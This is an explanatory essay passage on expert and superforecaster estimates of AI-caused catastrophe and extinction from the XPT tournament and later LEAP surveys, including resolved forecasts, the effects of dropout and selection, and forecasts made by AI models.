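In nearly every XPT group, answers ran from zero to about 75%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, cites this spread as evidence against estimating "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that an airline passenger's risk of dying in a crash comes from a century of records, while nobody has measured or calculated anything to get a P(doom). She thinks that taking a median, even the 4.75% of the general existential-risk experts, only turns many baseless numbers into one. Shendruk was one of several writers who objected to such estimates after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

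Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging these numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops, so even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been useless. He sees more value in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, because people can observe whether these happen.

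Shendruk is right that nobody has measured the chance of extinction, but having records would not necessarily solve the problem. titotal describes a dataset of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, but this means extrapolating across seven orders of magnitude from data that cover three. titotal does not trust the result and thinks extinction estimates in general confuse people more than they help.

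The tournament measured opinion, and the huge spread that Shendruk cites is one of its findings. The public cannot learn from one famous researcher's P(doom) how many well-informed people would give a figure a thousand times lower.

Karger argues for collecting the numbers because officials who debate AI policy already assume some level of risk, usually without stating it. Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that a verbal estimate such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). Published estimates at least let people say whether they are more or less worried than the participants were, and why. Karger compares this to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has recorded expectations about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he would like to track beliefs about extinction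 over time in the same way. Unlike inflation forecasts, however, estimates of extinction by 2100 can't be checked within a few years.

He suggests that anyone whose decision depends on the risk should try both 0.38% and 3% and see whether the decision changes, rather than treat one group's estimate as the truth. In a study of whether scientific research does more good than harm, the economist Matt Clancy found that the answer depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

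## What later evidence says about the estimates

Conclusions like Clancy's depend on whether one uses the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. The available evidence about which figure deserves more trust is indirect. It concerns who took part, how well they predicted other things, and what similar groups have said since.

### Who joined and who dropped out

The experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity. About 42% of experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to passages of the working paper that readers quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Readers may suspect that the institute found that experts feared AI because it had recruited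 people who already did.

Attendance doesn't prove this, since someone who had studied AI and concluded it was dangerous would have good reason to go to such a meetup. The 42% also covers experts from every field, not just the 30 or so AI specialists. And the experts didn't just repeat the movement's usual numbers. One reader expected people with these ties to give low estimates for nuclear war, like Ord's 0.1%. The nuclear experts' median was 0.55%, and that was for extinction alone, a narrower outcome than Ord's.

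Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the name through their accuracy on short-range questions, where expecting little change is often right. That habit could mislead them about a fast-moving technology.

In the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Another reader argues that spending months on forecasts is normal for a superforecaster but a strange choice for an expert, so the experts who joined and stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader suggests giving participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on unrelated subjects. A participant replied that he stayed because he had made a commitment, believed in the project and wanted the money, which sounds more like conscientiousness than openness.

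Dropout can also change the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose seven experts answer 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 40%, so the median is 6%. If the people who said 0.5%, 6%, 20% and 40% leave, the median of the other three is 3%. Dropout may account for part of the fall in the AI experts' median from 6% to 3%.

A reader noted that some other good forecasters put AI risk higher than the typical superforecaster did, including Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, and the forecasting website Metaculus. Hadshar lists Metaculus's estimates as 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for AI extinction, both between those of the tournament's two groups. The reader admitted that these were only a handful of examples, which had come to mind because one blogger had praised them.

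### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted what others would say, gave lower estimates of AI risk. The table shows Hadshar's medians for the top-scoring fifth of each group.

| Outcome | Top-scoring fifth | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
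| | AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| | AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The top experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, which is less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts and below the superforecasters' 0.38%. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting the future, both headline figures are too high, and the experts' is much too high. Hadshar cites evidence that forecasters with high reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unknown whether they are also more accurate over decades.

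The scores may instead reflect how well people knew their peers. Superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, which gave them an advantage unrelated to AI.

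That does not explain why sceptical experts scored better than worried ones. A possible reason is that people tend to assume others think as they do. An expert who puts the risk at 5% and expects superforecasters to agree will overestimate their median by a factor of 13, while one who puts it at 0.4% and makes the same assumption will be almost exactly right. The second expert scores better without knowing any more about AI or superforecasters.

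This can't be the whole explanation either. If everyone had guessed that others shared their view, the best scores would have gone to people whose own estimates lay between the two groups' medians, 0.38% and 3%. But the top superforecasters' median was only 0.088%. The samples are small, though, and the experts' figure is the median of only five people's answers.

### Why so few people changed their minds

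Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and cite two findings as support. People who were strongly concerned about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

The first finding is ambiguous, because someone with good reasons to expect dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is more telling, because misjudging other participants' beliefs is a mistake whatever AI turns out to do. It also fits the idea that worried experts lost reciprocal points by assuming that others shared their worry. Still, someone who misjudges what others believe can be right about AI.

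Participants who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement mostly blamed the format. One said he had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he ever had in a comment thread, and throughout the tournament he had wanted to set up calls. Another would have preferred teams of three to five people. A third mentioned that experts had dropped out, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

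A later project by the institute used a more cooperative format. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The two sides remained far apart. Hadshar reports that the concerned participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A wide gap is unsurprising because the institute chose people who disagreed, but the result makes it less likely that the XPT's comment threads alone explain why its participants continued to disagree.

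### Forecasts that have already resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of those 38 questions, which it summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

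Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI's actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The three tests are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

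| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio measures how strongly one result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1. However, all four reflect the same general improvement in AI, so together they may be worth little more than one of them, perhaps three or four to one. This evidence favours the experts on how fast AI improves, but someone can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will kill people.

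Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate and AI specialists were different people, but perhaps specialists generally expect too much of their own technology, and AI happened to advance fast enough to make the higher forecasts more accurate.

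The study also found that both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the first algorithm but not the second. Neither algorithm is much use for forecasting human extinction, which has never happened and has no trend to extend.

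The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe. Among XPT participants, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant. This also weakens the case for trusting people with high reciprocal scores. That case rested partly on the fact that they tend to be accurate in the short run, but people who were accurate in the short run did not give lower estimates of risk.

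One reason for the missing correlation may be that the two sides expected similar things in the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, as quoted by a reader, reported "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. When both sides make the same prediction, the outcome can't show which is more accurate. The groups differed more clearly on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

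### Whether faster AI progress would close the gap

If superforecasters gave low estimates only because they expected AI to improve slowly, they should move close to the experts if they assume fast improvement. In the follow-up survey after the tournament, participants made roughly this assumption: that AGI had arisen by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change. A second version assumed "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Hadshar gives the respondents' medians.

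| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold and the experts' threefold, so a sixfold gap remained for 2100. To see what this implies, suppose that AI can cause extinction this century only if AGI arrives by 2070. Then

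P(extinction by AI) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction, given AGI by 2070).

This implies that superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 0.225% / 1% = 22.5%, and experts at 2% / 6% = 33%. The ninefold difference in their estimates would therefore be the product of a 1.5-fold difference over whether AGI arrives and a sixfold difference over what happens afterwards. Teams wrote a lot about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, but on these figures most of their disagreement would remain even if it did.

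The groups' estimates are much closer in relative terms for 2200 than for 2100. Given AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the probability of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts put it at 6% and 7%. Many superforecasters apparently thought that AGI could end humanity but would take more than thirty years to do so.

These figures are fragile, though. The same experts gave 6% assuming AGI and 3% assuming transformative AI, and with 23 people a few different answers could move either median a long way. The wording also differs, since the first row is about extinction by AI, but the conditional questions were about "human extinction", with no cause named and no definition given. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster had already given 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert 6%. If the conditional questions are taken literally, assuming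 AGI added nothing to either group's total. Most people probably took the question to be about AI, in which case the comparison makes sense, but nobody can tell how many did.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 survey, in which experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

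### What experts and AI models forecast in 2026

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe defined almost the same way as the XPT's. The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the medians for slow and rapid progress come from the institute's post on the survey. The last row gives forecasts by AI models.

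| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| – if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| – if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP experts gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the XPT's AI experts had given without any assumption about its pace. LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, close to the XPT superforecasters' 9% and half the XPT experts' 20%.

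The XPT and LEAP drew on different experts, so LEAP's lower median may not mean that experts have become less worried since 2022. The XPT figures come from about 30 AI specialists who were willing to spend months on a tournament about threats to humanity. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. If economists have always worried less about AI than AI-risk specialists have, including 60 of them would lower the median even if nobody had changed their mind. The figures for 2030 are similar, but the XPT's forecast covered just over eight years and LEAP's about four and a half. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the risk per year is about one and a half times as high in LEAP's forecast.

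LEAP asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to estimate AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A higher rating does not necessarily mean that they expect more danger, and a majority of each group thought that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

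The institute's post on the ninth survey gives no superforecaster medians for AI catastrophe, so it does not show whether the old gap between superforecasters and experts persists. For a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters gave 70% and experts 62%. Superforecasters in 2026 clearly saw AI as dangerous, but their forecast for this smaller disaster is weak evidence of how likely they thought one that kills 800 million people was.

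The AI models' forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the institute launched in September 2026. Four leading models each search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO publishes the median. The median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19%. That figure and the 12.3% for a catastrophe caused by AI are close to the 20% and 12% that the XPT's experts gave in 2022.

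The match is weak evidence that those experts were right, because the models can look up the XPT online and were presumably trained on many discussions of it. The models' forecasts also differ, with Anthropic's Opus 5 giving a 1.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%.

AI models have a good record on ordinary questions. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was so small that it could easily have been luck. The blogger Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how its performance declines on less traditional ones. A forecast for 2100 is among the least traditional, and the models' record is no better evidence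 of its accuracy than the superforecasters' record was in 2022.
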